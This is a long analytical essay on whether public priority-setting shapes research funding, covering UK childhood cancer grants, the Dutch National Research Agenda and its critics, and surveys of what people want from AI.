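Bish and colleagues counted the whole of a grant under every question it addressed, so the amounts in the table add up to about £140 million over all 23 questions, £27 million more than the funders awarded. A £200,000 laboratory study of a drug to prevent leukaemia from returning could add £200,000 to both the first question and the fifth. The £94.2 million is therefore the full value of every grant that addressed better treatments, even though this was only a secondary aim for 76 of the 365 studies.

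The first question is also extremely broad, covering effective and easier-to-tolerate treatments for any childhood cancer, including cancers that have come back. Almost any research on treatment could serve that aim, much as almost any medical software could serve the common hope that AI will cure disease. Every one of the 452 studies matched at least one of the 23 questions. If the list covers everything that funders paid for, a match is very weak evidence that they considered the list.

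The dates are another reason not to treat a match between grants and priorities as evidence that the priorities redirected funding. The grants begin in January 2020, but the partnership's priorities became public only in 2022, according to *Mapping funding of childhood cancer research priorities*, by CCLG, the children's cancer charity that helped set up the partnership. Funders who awarded the earlier grants can't have been following the list, because they hadn't seen it. Bish and colleagues don't report separate results for grants made before and after publication. That comparison would have been a better test, though even a rise in matching grants after 2022 might have happened without the list.

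The five questions with no matching grants are more informative than the questions with matches. The researchers counted even secondary aims, and the smallest grant in their data was only £2,520, so even one small study of hospital life would have been counted. They may have missed a few studies, because eight funders declined to take part, nine did not reply, and the team left out grants for infrastructure such as databases and core staff. Hospitals can also improve food and visiting hours without commissioning research. But these explanations are unlikely to account for the lack of grants on all five questions.

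The spending does not clearly go against the partnership's wishes. The partnership put effective and kinder treatments at the top, and most of the money went there. Participants ranked the questions but did not divide up a budget, so we can't tell from the list whether they wanted 80% of the money to go to treatments, or 30%. A trial of a new drug also costs far more than a study of emotional support, so funding the two equally would make little sense. The results are strong evidence that funders neglected some of the questions, but much weaker evidence that they spent too much on treatments.

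Part of the problem may be that no funder is responsible for the whole list. After the partnership finished, 16 funders met to discuss it, and most thought they were already funding roughly what they should. Bish and colleagues wonder whether each funder assumed somebody else was paying for the rest, or had other priorities. The team's full report, *Mapping funding of UK childhood cancer research against the James Lind Alliance* (2026), also covers the funders' published strategies and statements of priorities. Twenty-nine of the 30 funders mentioned better treatments, but nine of the 23 questions, including three of the top ten, did not appear in any funder's documents. Only three organisations said they were aligning their strategies with the list. The report recommends that funders agree on who will pay for what, so that no question is left out.

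In palliative care, researchers have carried out a similar exercise twice, in 2017 and 2023. Bish and colleagues report that the second exercise found some new funding for the top 11 priorities, but the top priority, care outside normal working hours, ranked only ninth of the 11 for direct funding. Funding therefore followed the ranking only partly, in one of the few cases where anyone has checked.

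### NIHR's standing call

NIHR now has a standing call for research on the Alliance's priorities. It dates from about 2022, when a list of *NIHR funding opportunities* included it, and Fuse's *Funding opportunities* still listed it as open in July 2026. Researchers can apply through several NIHR programmes, which together cover subjects from testing treatments to organising care.

Applicants to this call must address a listed priority to be eligible, whereas in an ordinary competition a top ten is one of many arguments for a grant. The call is therefore closer to the old health departments' practice of choosing topics first, which produced a wider range of trials.

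NIHR sometimes goes further and picks out particular questions. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* describes a round that highlights palliative care, after Marie Curie led an update of the priority list for that field in 2025. NIHR wanted studies of how to help people die well at home and how to better care for people who have several illnesses or live alone. An earlier round had highlighted the updated list's first priority, better care for people with dementia.

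However, the call doesn't commit NIHR to funding any particular question. Each programme accepts only proposals within its own remit, as NIHR's *Research for Patient Benefit March 2025* (2025) specifies for one of them. A priority that fits no programme, or that no researcher wants to study, will stay unfunded. Staley and colleagues had already found that some calls based on a top ten attracted few good proposals. Some charities responded by bringing researchers together to prepare for research on a new subject, which an open call doesn't do by itself.

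There seem to be no published totals for what the call has funded. The nearest figures come from a related call for research recommended by NICE, the body that writes clinical guidance for the health service. By about September 2024, that call had attracted 80 applications and led to 16 studies worth £29 million, including £3.65 million for a study of heavy bleeding in childbirth. A standing call can produce research on a list of chosen questions, but the same teams might have won money for the same studies in NIHR's ordinary competitions. To find out, NIHR would have to compare the share of its budget that went to listed questions before and after the call began.

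## The Dutch National Research Agenda and the dispute over public steering of science

In April 2015 the Netherlands invited all its residents to put questions to scientists on any subject, whereas Britain's priority-setting partnerships ask patients and clinicians about one condition at a time. The organisers turned the questions into a national research agenda, which the government had commissioned from the Knowledge Coalition, an alliance of universities, research institutes, employers' federations and the national research council, NWO. The government wanted a small number of themes and warned in its letter that "not every important matter should be included".

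The organisers advertised on a popular television talk show and received 11,700 questions. Some were practical, such as whether wind farms affect the weather, and others were more fanciful. In their *Introduction* to a book of essays about the agenda, De Graaf, Molenaar and Rinnooy Kan (2017) quote one about whether a funicular to the moon would be possible. De Graaf and Rinnooy Kan chaired the process, and Molenaar was its secretary.

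### How 11,700 questions became 140

The organisers' account, *From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*, by the Steering Committee of the Dutch National Research Agenda, counts 7,080 questions from individuals and 4,620 from organisations. But the individuals could well include scientists. The first official evaluation, *Excellentie door verbinding* (2022), by the Externe evaluatiecommissie NWA, estimates that about half the questions came from the world of science. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, reports suspicions that scientists asked about their own fields to attract money and attention.

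The agenda therefore mixed the public's interests with those of researchers from the start, and the totals don't show how the two differed. People also didn't rank the questions they sent in, so nobody learned which they thought should come first.

The committee had planned to assess every question, but there were too many. It used software to sort them into groups, and five juries of scientists then reorganised the groups.

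| Stage | Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public call, April 2015 | Residents and organisations | 11,700 questions |
| First grouping | Software, then the juries | 248 clusters |
| After three conferences in June | The juries | 195 clusters |
| Final editing | A writing group and an editorial panel | 140 questions |
| Publication, November 2015 | Members of the Knowledge Coalition | 16 "routes" linking related questions |
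| By the start of the funding programme in 2018 | Networks of researchers and other organisations | 25 routes |

The juries wrote one overarching question for each cluster. Each question had to be challenging, ground-breaking and possible to study within ten years. It also needed prominent Dutch research groups capable of the work, or a convincing case for creating them. That last rule favoured subjects in which Dutch science was already strong.

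Grouping also hid how often people had asked about a subject. Each jury covered one broad area of science and produced between 40 and 59 clusters, although the busiest jury had 4,455 questions and the quietest had 1,266. A cluster therefore represented at least 75 questions on average in the busiest area and at most 32 in the quietest. The number of questions is a poor measure of public demand, since any organisation could send in dozens, but the final list of 140 left out even that information.

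Nearly 300 of the questions, or almost 2.5%, were about dementia and ageing, a high share for a medical subject, according to *Wishes for the future of science*, a study from the Radboud university medical centre in Nijmegen. Citizens asked relevant questions that professionals had not. None of the first 16 routes was specifically about dementia or ageing, and the study proposed adding one.

### What grouping did to a question

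Technopolis quotes one of the original questions as "Do wind parks influence weather patterns in the environment?" A meteorologist could start by comparing temperature, wind and humidity on either side of the turbines, and would know roughly what an answer would look like. One of the 140 final questions is "What is the importance of biodiversity and how do we preserve it?" That is too broad for any single study to answer, though thousands could contribute.

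Suppose a jury had merged the wind-park question with others into "How does renewable energy affect the environment?", and NWO had then funded a study of birds that fly into turbines. The study would fit the merged question but would not answer the original one about the weather. Governments run the same risk when they use software to summarise thousands of consultation replies.

Some questions lost little detail. "Is there alien life?", one of the final 140, reads like something a member of the public might have sent in. The online version of the agenda also linked the final questions to the original ones, so researchers could still find the detail. Some questions already had answers, and scientists gave lectures in the living rooms of seven people who had asked them.

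### Where the money went

The agenda began without any money. WTMC's *National Science Agenda*, a notice from a Dutch graduate school, records that the science minister later allocated €20 million to it. In 2017 the government approved eight starter projects of up to €2.5 million each, for a total of up to €20 million. In 2018 the education ministry put NWO in charge of a lasting programme, and by 2020 its yearly budget was €130 million.

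The programme has four parts. The largest part funds consortia in which researchers from several disciplines work with outside organisations on subjects related to the routes. Another funds research on themes that ministries propose and help pay for. Of the two smaller parts, one supports the route networks, including small experimental projects, and the other supports communication with the public.

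Technopolis Group counts about €200 million for 190 projects by the end of 2021, in amounts from €50,000 to €10 million. It found that most questions were "not addressed at all", but doesn't specify whether this means the 11,700 original questions or the 140. The difference matters because 190 projects couldn't be expected to cover 11,700 questions, but could in principle have covered each of the 140 at least once. An even split of the money would have given each of the 140 questions about €1.4 million, more than the average project's €1.05 million or so.

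Technopolis reports that researchers complained the budget was far too small to answer all 140 questions. It was certainly too small for questions as broad as the one on biodiversity. But a small budget can't explain why most questions got nothing, if Technopolis was counting those 140.

The rules for applicants are a better explanation. In the first call for consortia, applicants could treat the agenda as inspiration and did not have to address any of its questions. The Externe evaluatiecommissie NWA found that the link between the agenda and the winning projects was weak as a result. NWO's calls did not explicitly name the 140 questions until 2020. Most route networks told the committee they saw little or no connection between their agendas and the projects NWO funded.

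Applicants also told the committee that proposals regularly lost even when they fitted a route's agenda well and involved outside partners closely. Some thought reviewers gave too much weight to conventional measures of scientific excellence, such as publications and citations. The committee added that the routes' agendas were so general that it was often unclear what problem the research was supposed to solve. Universities and their hospitals led most of the winning consortia and received by far the largest share of the money, much of which paid for doctoral projects.

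The committee found a much closer link between demand and research in the part of the programme that involves ministries. A ministry brings a problem, usually pays half the cost, and helps draft the call. But civil servants already had ways to commission research, so this is not strong evidence that the public's questions redirected any money.

The programme probably changed who takes part in research. *Brief van de minister van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2022), a letter to parliament from the education ministry, reports that more than 1,600 organisations had joined the programme's projects by 2022. Nearly 900 of them were public authorities or organisations from outside research, such as patient groups, museums and companies. But NWO could have required such partnerships without asking the public for questions.

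### Why nobody chose

Technopolis believes the Knowledge Coalition made no choices because it clustered the questions instead of selecting among them. This is the critics' main complaint. Neth-ER's *We give focus to Dutch research in the years to come* reports that Rinnooy Kan had said the questions would "give focus to Dutch research", but the 140 questions cover everything from healthcare to the origin of the universe and leave very little out.

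The organisers admit that they put off choosing. The juries grouped as many questions as they could, the conferences grouped them further, and the Knowledge Coalition then drew routes through the grouped questions. The Steering Committee expected workshops in 2016 to set priorities among the themes, but after them the number of routes had risen from 16 to 25.

In *A Plurality of Voices*, Molenaar explains why the organisers favoured breadth. A country that specialises too narrowly may close a department it later needs to respond to an unforeseen problem. New ideas also often come from unexpected collaborations, and a varied research system offers more possible partners. Molenaar therefore thinks researchers, companies and public bodies had to form connections before anyone could sensibly set priorities.

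This is a good reason to keep supporting many fields, but a weaker reason for one programme to cover them all. Universities and NWO had other money for the subjects the agenda left out. The government had also asked for research that needed national coordination, which is a much narrower aim than representing all of Dutch science.

The organisers' practical reasons are more convincing. They had nine months, and the coalition's members represented very different institutions. Molenaar reports that nearly every party feared at some point that the agenda would move research money away from it. There was no new money, so prioritising one subject would probably have meant a cut for a party whose agreement the coalition needed. The Steering Committee says that the lack of extra funding removed an important incentive to choose.

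A firmer choice might not have changed much research. In *National Research Agendas*, De Haas cites a study which found that an earlier Dutch policy of concentrating money on a few key areas had only a limited effect on the number of publications in those areas. De Haas also cites evidence that researchers are good at translating the government's broad goals into concrete terms. They may change what they study, or they may describe their existing work in new words, as some British researchers did with patients' top tens.

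De Haas, who worked for the agenda's secretariat, also compared priorities across 15 countries with well-developed research policies. Energy, sustainability, food and health appear on many of the lists, whether ministries, scientists or the public helped write them. (De Graaf and colleagues say all earlier national agendas were top-down, but De Haas notes that Denmark had held a broad public hearing online.) Asking the public seems to have made little difference to the practical themes, at least when they are described this broadly.

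The first 16 routes on the Dutch list included the arts, the origin of life, and the building blocks of matter, space and time, none of which appears on the other lists in the comparison. Molenaar was heartened that many citizens had asked about such things without thinking of practical use. The public may therefore have helped to protect basic research, though the coalition's universities also had strong reasons to include it.

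### Sharper choices in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 the evaluation committee called for more steering by society and clearer choices about which problems were most urgent. It wanted organisations outside science to have an equal say in those choices. For example, it proposed that the body overseeing the programme have five members with a social perspective, five with a scientific one, and an independent chair. The minister accepted the committee's recommendations, and NWO promised to look into planning the programme by theme.

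NWO is now much more selective. *Onderzoek op Routes door Consortia 2025* (2025), the call for that year's consortia, offers up to €81 million for 12 themes, each put forward by a different route. NWO will fund at most one project per theme, for up to €6.75 million, and won't move unspent money to another theme. Applications closed on 3 February 2026.

Many of the themes are far more specific than the 140 questions. They include safe and recyclable children's toys, solar panels on farmland, and polarisation in a digital age. Two others, on new forms of symmetry in physics and on evolution on Earth and beyond, don't require applicants to aim for any change in society.

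Thirteen of the 25 routes had no theme in this round, so NWO has clearly accepted that some subjects must wait. It is much less clear that the public has gained influence, because the route networks, made up of researchers and organisations, proposed the themes, and the underlying questions are still those of 2015. Nobody had asked the public to compare those questions, so a citizen who cared about the one on toys in 2015 could not know whether it ranked above any other.

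*Evaluatie NWO* (2026), a later review of the whole research council covering 2020 to 2024, suggests that the wider problem remains. It found more attention to themes that matter to society, but also research agendas that did not fit together because NWO spread its work over many separate initiatives. Some researchers still worried that more themes would leave less room for research they chose themselves.

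These disputes may get harder as research funding falls, because a new priority is then more likely to take money from existing work. *Startnotitie bijeenkomst Toekomstbestendig financieren* (2025), a discussion paper from the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies science and society, describes a sharp rise in public research funding under one government and cuts under the next.

### Polanyi's case against steering science

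Many Dutch academics had objected to having an agenda at all. The classic argument on their side is "The Republic of Science" (1962), by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi imagines a group of people assembling a huge jigsaw puzzle. If they can all see the table, each piece one person fits shows the others what to try next. A group that has to wait for instructions from a single organiser can achieve no more than the organiser could alone.

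No one can survey all of science, but each scientist understands a few neighbouring subjects well enough to judge the work there, and these overlapping areas together cover the whole. Polanyi concludes that scientists coordinate best when they choose their own problems based on what others have just found, and that an outside authority can stop research but can't usefully direct it.

Polanyi thinks the uses of research are even harder to predict than the results. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC radio programme what practical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of one, though the first atomic bomb exploded within months.

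The argument is strong for subjects such as symmetry in physics, where the most promising next step depends on results that few people outside the field can follow. It is weaker when the public has a specific, practical question. Research on how to make hospital less miserable for children with cancer would have fairly predictable uses, yet the British funders covered earlier paid for none. Scientists who respond mainly to one another's discoveries could neglect this question indefinitely, because answering it wouldn't help other scientists with their own work.

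Such a study may add little to science, as Polanyi could reply, but taxpayers also want things from research other than scientific progress. Polanyi wanted scientific opinion to move money towards the fields where it would add most to science. A government can't use that standard to decide how much progress in physics to give up for better care.

Government policy already favoured nine industrial sectors before 2015, so Dutch science was not self-governing even then. The philosophers Claassen and Düwell describe the agenda as continuing a trend towards shared research priorities, but breaking with it by letting people other than scientists and organised private interests help set them. Polanyi's argument gives no particular reason to exclude the public if ministries and companies would otherwise steer research.

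Molenaar replies that research is never free of agendas. Young scientists follow the plans of their supervisors and departments, and older ones tend to stay with their existing lines of research. Lucky discoveries also happen in every kind of research, including work with a practical aim.

This shows that an agenda need not destroy science, but it doesn't quite answer Polanyi. A physics department's plans come from people who know the neighbouring work, and Polanyi thinks outsiders lack that knowledge. Directed research can produce surprises, but Molenaar offers no evidence that it produces as many as undirected research.

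Scheffer and Bollen raise a more moderate objection. They welcome a dialogue with the public because it makes scientists less likely to overlook important subjects, but they oppose turning the results into a ranking of research areas, which they think is bound to be biased. The first version of the Dutch agenda came close to what they wanted, since it collected ideas without ranking them. As a result, it had little influence on which projects won.

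### Whether scientists ask better questions

The sociologist Herman van de Werfhorst attacked the Dutch process more directly. His *The Art of Asking Questions, and why Scientists Are Better at it* argues that asking research questions is a skill. In his view, a good question comes from a theory, so that its answer applies to more than one case, and belongs to a larger problem. For example, a question about how teachers advise pupils on secondary school can be part of a larger one about how inequality passes from parents to children.

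Van de Werfhorst found many of the 140 questions poor by this standard. "How can we manage water carefully in the future?" describes a challenge for society but doesn't specify what a researcher should find out. A question about the causes and consequences of migration was better, except for the part about how "we" should deal with it.

The criticism of these questions is fair, but it doesn't show that the public asks bad ones. Juries of scientists drafted these questions, and staff from the coalition's institutions edited them. The original question about wind parks is far easier to study than the final one about water. Part of what Van de Werfhorst blames on public involvement came from merging thousands of questions into 140.

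Choosing a problem is also a different task from turning it into a study. Parents of a disabled child know that continence problems dominate their day, and a researcher knows how to design a trial of a treatment. Van de Werfhorst nearly concedes this by proposing that scientists help outside organisations formulate their questions. The remaining disagreement is about who should decide which problems deserve funding, and skill in framing questions doesn't settle that.

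Van de Werfhorst has a stronger argument about problems people don't know they have. Many Dutch policymakers believed that any child with ability and motivation could reach every level of education, but researchers found that parents' background affected the advice teachers gave about secondary schools, even among children with the same intelligence and test results. People who think a system is fair are unlikely to ask for research into its unfairness. This is a good reason to keep some money for research that nobody outside science has requested, but it doesn't justify leaving the public out of decisions about the rest.

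The two sides also disagree about trust. Molenaar argues that scientists can't take their authority for granted and that they look self-interested when they demand money without conditions. Involving the public, in Molenaar's view, should make people more willing to support research. Van de Werfhorst replies that the people who sent in questions were probably well educated and already trusted science, so the exercise may have widened the gap between them and everyone else. Van de Werfhorst adds that only half of Dutch voters trust their parliament, even though they elect it.

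The comparison with parliament proves little, because people might trust an unelected parliament even less. The point about education is plausible, but Van de Werfhorst has no data on who took part and says more research would be needed. Molenaar says the process increased public support for science but cites no measurement of it.

### Kitcher's informed citizens

The philosopher Philip Kitcher offers a way to give the public control over research without relying on whatever people happen to ask for. He calls it well-ordered science and describes it in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). He imagines a group of people who represent all the points of view in a society. They start with their own wishes for research. Experts then explain what scientists already know and might be able to find out, and the members explain their needs to one another.

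Everyone revises their wishes in light of this, and the group tries to agree on which goals matter most, voting if it can't. Experts estimate which projects are most likely to achieve those goals, and the group decides how to divide the money. Science is well ordered if its priorities match those that such a discussion would produce. Kitcher rejects simply letting people vote on research without learning about the options, which he calls vulgar democracy.

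This answers part of Van de Werfhorst's objection. Citizens who had heard the evidence about teachers' advice might well ask for more research on unequal schools. But somebody had to do the first study before they could hear about it, so even well-ordered science would need to leave scientists some freedom to look for problems.

The ideal is also hard to apply. Nobody can observe what perfectly informed citizens would choose, so almost any funder can claim that its budget matches their wishes. The experts who inform the group also have an interest in defending their own fields. If they describe the prospects for a new drug in detail and mention psychological support only in passing, the group may think it reached its own conclusion when the experts largely determined it.

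The Dutch agenda doesn't test Kitcher's proposal, although both involve the public in setting priorities. People typed their questions at home, before hearing any evidence or anyone else's needs. About 900 people later discussed the results at the June conferences, but their job was to refine and combine the clusters. They had no budget to divide.

A later Dutch project came closer. In *Democratising science?*, Van der Stoep, Harambam and Willems (2025) describe nine meetings on climate research, held in four regions between November 2023 and May 2024. Citizens first discussed among themselves what mattered to them. Climate researchers and policymakers then joined the small groups as participants rather than lecturers, and each region agreed on a set of priorities. In all, 114 citizens and 41 professionals took part.

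The organisers wanted to choose participants by lottery so that the group would resemble the population. They approached people in the street and offered €50 per event, but too few signed up, so they let everyone who registered attend. The participants still varied in age, sex and education, but people who volunteer to discuss climate research for two days probably care about it more than most people do.

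Officials responsible for the research agenda had hoped for new themes and questions. They decided that past and current research broadly covered the citizens' priorities, and took this as confirmation that their own work was adequate. The British funders of childhood cancer research reacted to the patients' list in much the same way.

The officials may have been right. If informed citizens want roughly what scientists already study, science on this subject is fairly well ordered and little needs redirecting. But the officials were judging their own programme, and broad priorities are easy to match with existing projects, as happened with the childhood cancer list. Van der Stoep and colleagues want everyone who decides the research agenda to make a formal commitment before the next discussions begin.

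## What people say they want AI to do

The Dutch officials found it easy to match citizens' broad priorities with research they were already funding. Hopes for AI are often just as broad, and people list very different hopes depending on how they are asked. In late 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran two of the largest studies on the subject. In one, curing disease came first by a wide margin. In the other, fewer than one person in ten most wanted AI to solve society's problems, and twice as many most wanted help with their work.

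### Two studies with different rankings

The first study, the Public Record (Anthropic, 2026), is an online survey of 51,993 people aged 16 or over in the United States. The polling company YouGov ran it in November and December 2025 and weighted the answers to match the population by state, age, gender, education and ethnicity. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. The most common choice was curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's (48%), followed by helping people with disabilities (36%). Making technological progress and making life easier tied for third at 23%. Therapy and reducing loneliness were near the bottom.

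The national margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, so chance can't explain why curing disease leads by 12 points. But weighting doesn't correct for everything. The survey left out people who aren't online, and people who join a survey panel may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

The second study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, covers 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries. A version of Claude interviewed them during one week in December 2025. Anthropic (2025) had introduced this interview tool after testing it on 1,250 professionals. For this study, Anthropic invited users whose personal accounts were at least two weeks old and told them to expect an interview of 10 to 15 minutes.

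The main question about hopes was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The interviewer then asked follow-up questions based on the answer. Afterwards, a classifier, also built on Claude, used each interview to sort the person's main wish into one of nine categories.

| What the person most wanted | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence: less routine work, more time for difficult work | 18.8% |
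| Personal transformation: growth, wellbeing, better health | 13.7% |
| Life management: help with schedules and mental load | 13.5% |
| Time freedom: more time for family, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation: solving problems such as disease, poverty and climate change | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

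This ranking depends on how Anthropic divided the categories. Anthropic points out that life management, time freedom and financial independence are all ways of making room for the rest of life. Together they account for 34% of users, compared with about 28% for professional excellence and entrepreneurship combined. Work therefore ranks first among the nine original categories but second when related categories are combined. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* concluded from the same interviews that people most wanted time.

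### Why the percentages can't be compared

The two studies differ in almost every way that could affect the result, so they are not evidence that Americans care five times as much about curing disease (48%) as Claude users care about all of society's problems (9.4%).

| | Public Record | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | A weighted sample of Americans | Claude users worldwide who accepted an invitation |
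| What they were asked | Their hopes for AI | What AI would do "for you" |
| Possible answers | A list of 17 | Anything |
| Answers counted per person | Three | One |
| Who chose the category | The respondent | A Claude-based classifier |

The number of answers alone makes a large difference to the percentages. If people had picked three of the 17 hopes at random, each hope would have appeared on 3 ÷ 17, or about 18%, of the lists. If the classifier had assigned people to the nine categories at random, each category would have had 1 ÷ 9, or about 11%, of the people. By this rough standard, curing disease was 2.7 times as popular as expected by chance, professional excellence was 1.7 times as popular, and societal transformation was slightly less popular. Adjusting for chance reduces the ratio between curing disease and societal transformation from five to about three. The comparison is still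 imperfect because some categories are much broader than others.

Someone who most wants more time with their children, and next a cure for Alzheimer's, counts towards curing disease in the survey but not in the interviews. Anthropic reports only the combined figure for the three choices, so curing disease could have been the second or third choice for many of the 48%.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. A healthy 25-year-old who is asked what AI should do "for you" will probably think of paperwork before cancer, but may sincerely choose curing cancer from a list of hopes for AI in general.

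The list of options probably affects the answers too, just as more American voters named the economy when they heard it on a list. In Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025), the quarter of American adults who rated AI's benefits for society as high explained why in their own words. Efficiency was the main reason for 41% of them. Another 23% mentioned expanding what people and technology can do, including faster progress in medicine and science and better access to information.

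Pew did not survey Claude users specifically, and it asked about society. Its respondents also answered without a list, yet efficiency still came well ahead of medical progress. This suggests that the list explains a good part of the difference between Anthropic's two studies. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Pew put this question only to people who already saw large benefits, and it asked them to explain their rating rather than say what they wanted from AI.

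Claude users are also unusual. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), only 6% of American adults use Claude. Only 16% of American adults expect AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40% expect a negative one. Among the people Anthropic interviewed, 67% were positive about AI overall, and the share was at least 60% in every country. Pew asked people for a prediction, while Anthropic rated the tone of whole interviews, but that difference is very unlikely to explain such a large gap on its own.

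Finally, some answers were hard to classify. One Polish software engineer hoped that AI would help find a cure for their daughter's neural disorder. Anthropic presents this as an example of societal transformation, which it defines as a wish for broad benefit "rather than personal gain", but it could as easily count as a wish for one's family. In the personal transformation category, 8% wanted help with their physical health. The 9.4% is therefore not a count of people who want AI to cure disease.

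Many people first talked about productivity, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible, they talked about their families or their free time. A worker in Colombia said that greater efficiency had left time to cook with their mother. Good human interviewers ask such questions too, but almost any wish leads back to a more basic one if the interviewer keeps asking. Someone who wants a cure for cancer, for example, may want it so they can have more years with their family.

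Anthropic could find out which of these differences matters most by asking a random half of its next American sample the magic-wand question and showing the other half the list. It could also show the list to Claude users. If they chose curing disease as often as other Americans do, the apparent disagreement would be mostly due to the surveys' different methods.

For now, the Public Record is good evidence that curing disease is the most popular of the 17 hopes among Americans. It doesn't show how much money they would give to it, or whether they would prefer something not on the list. The interviews are better for discovering wishes that nobody would think to list, and the reasons behind them. For example, one person in Ukraine who cannot speak had built a text-to-speech program with Claude to talk with friends. The interview percentages describe the Claude users who took part, so we shouldn't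 treat them as the world's priorities.

### Criticisms of the interview study

The most common complaint is that the sample is narrow. Wodtke warns in *Before You Cite That Study* that everything the tool finds will reflect what Claude users think. The Next Web adds that the interviewer asked about positive visions first and was made by the company running the study. Anthropic acknowledges the narrow sample and the question order. In its report on the earlier test, it also says that people may answer differently when they know an AI is interviewing them about AI.

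Politeness towards the interviewer doesn't seem to have stopped people from criticizing AI. About 27% worried that AI is unreliable, the most common concern, and 19% said it had not yet delivered what they wanted. But people who had stopped using Claude because they disliked it weren't invited, so the study probably understates dissatisfaction.

Cotter, De and Kumar (2026), who study digital technology through interviews, object to using Claude as an interviewer in *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions*. They argue that an interviewer's life is part of the method. Someone who grew up poor may speak more freely about debt to a person with a similar background. A human interviewer can also reflect on how their position affects the conversation and report this to readers. In their view, Claude can do neither, so it collects qualitative data without doing qualitative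 research. They also complain that Anthropic did not specify what instructions or hypotheses it gave Claude for its follow-up questions.

For a study of priorities, the complaint about the interviewer's instructions seems more serious to me than the one about its lack of shared experience. If the interviewer had instructions to look for a deeper hope behind every practical one, that would help explain why so many people ended up in categories about free time and family. Shared experience matters more for understanding what a wish means to someone than for making a rough list of wishes. Human interviewers also could hardly have spoken to 80,000 people in 70 languages in a week.

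*AInterviewer* (2026) compared AI and trained human interviewers by randomly assigning participants to one or the other for an interview about how university students seek help. The AI-led interviews produced more text in total. The researchers rated the answers given to human interviewers as slightly more specific, at 3.8 out of 5 against 3.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. They call the results promising but don't think the tool can replace expert interviewers.

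An AI interviewer may also change the opinions it is supposed to record. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes a study in which people answered questions about immigration and tariffs, explained their views to an AI, and later answered the same questions again. Their views had become more polarised, but only by a tiny amount. These were established political opinions, and people who had never thought about what they wanted from AI might be easier to influence, though the study didn't test this.

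Anthropic's later analysis of the interviews, *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), compares people by occupation and career stage, but the interviewer hadn't asked about these directly, so Claude inferred them from passing remarks. Anthropic says the findings should be confirmed with ordinary surveys.

### How wishes differ between regions

In the interviews, wishes for AI varied with what people lacked. Users in Africa, South and Central Asia, the Middle East and Latin America were more likely to want help starting a business. An entrepreneur in Uganda said that funding is hard to get from there. Learning was the main wish of 8% of users worldwide, but of 13% in South Asia and 14% in Central Asia, where some mentioned a shortage of teachers. People in North America and Oceania more often wanted help managing their lives. Users in East Asia were the most likely to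 want personal transformation (19%) and financial independence (15%), and some wanted money to support their parents.

The worldwide figures mostly reflect the places where Claude has many users. About 38,000 of the interviews, nearly half, came from North America and Western Europe. Roughly 5,000, or 6%, came from South Asia, which has about a quarter of the world's population. Weighting the regions by population would therefore give learning a larger share. The weighted figures still wouldn't show the priorities of South Asians in general, since those who use Claude probably have better internet access and talk more about technology than their neighbours. Fewer than 1,000 interviews came from Central Asia, so its 14% is less certain.

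Independent surveys also find that people in poorer countries are more optimistic about AI than people in richer ones. GZERO Media (2026) reports a poll by the British research firm Public First of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to improve society, on balance, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Americans and Canadians were the most pessimistic. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found people in emerging economies more positive about AI and more trusting of it, even after allowing for differences in age and education.

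These surveys make it less likely that the regional pattern in Anthropic's interviews just reflects who uses Claude. But they mostly measure optimism, and hopeful people in Nigeria and Vietnam might want AI to do quite different things.

A survey by the polling company Ipsos (2026) for Google comes closer to asking about uses. In September and October 2025, Ipsos polled about 21,000 adults in 21 countries, including India, Nigeria, Brazil and Japan. Majorities were excited about AI for tutoring, medical diagnosis, developing medicines, cybersecurity and helping small businesses. That supports the idea that health and education have wide appeal. However, respondents could say they were excited about every use, so the results don't show which they would put first. Google also sells AI products for several of these purposes.

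### Where the public and AI experts disagree

Pew has asked the American public and AI experts the same questions, so comparing their answers is much fairer than comparing Anthropic's two studies. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes surveys of 5,410 adults and 1,013 experts, both from the second half of 2024. The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences who lived in the United States.

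The table comes from Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years*. It gives the percentage of each group who expected AI to have a positive effect on each area over the next 20 years.

| Area | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 44 | 84 |
| School education | 24 | 61 |
| How people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| The economy | 21 | 69 |
| Arts and entertainment | 20 | 48 |
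| News | 10 | 18 |
| Elections | 9 | 11 |

The experts were far more optimistic than the public about most areas, with a gap of 50 points on jobs, but both groups ranked the areas in nearly the same order. Medical care came first for both, and news and elections came last. The only difference was education, which ranked second among the public and fourth among experts, but the public's figures for second to fifth place were so close that their order means little.

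The public and the experts seem to agree on where AI is most likely to help, but disagree about how likely it is to help at all. This disagreement doesn't show that their priorities differ. A person may expect AI to do little for schools and still want companies to work on schools first because schools need the help. Pew also didn't ask the experts what they or their employers were working on.

The worries of the public and experts may be a better guide to how their priorities differ. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of the public were extremely or very concerned about job losses, compared with 25% of experts. The public was also more concerned about people losing touch with one another (57% to 37%). The two groups were about equally concerned about inaccurate information (66% of the public and 70% of experts) and biased decisions (55% of both). If experts alone chose which harms to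 work on, they would probably pay less attention to jobs and human relationships than the public would like.

The two groups largely agree about control. More than half of each wanted more say over how AI is used in their own lives, and more than half worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

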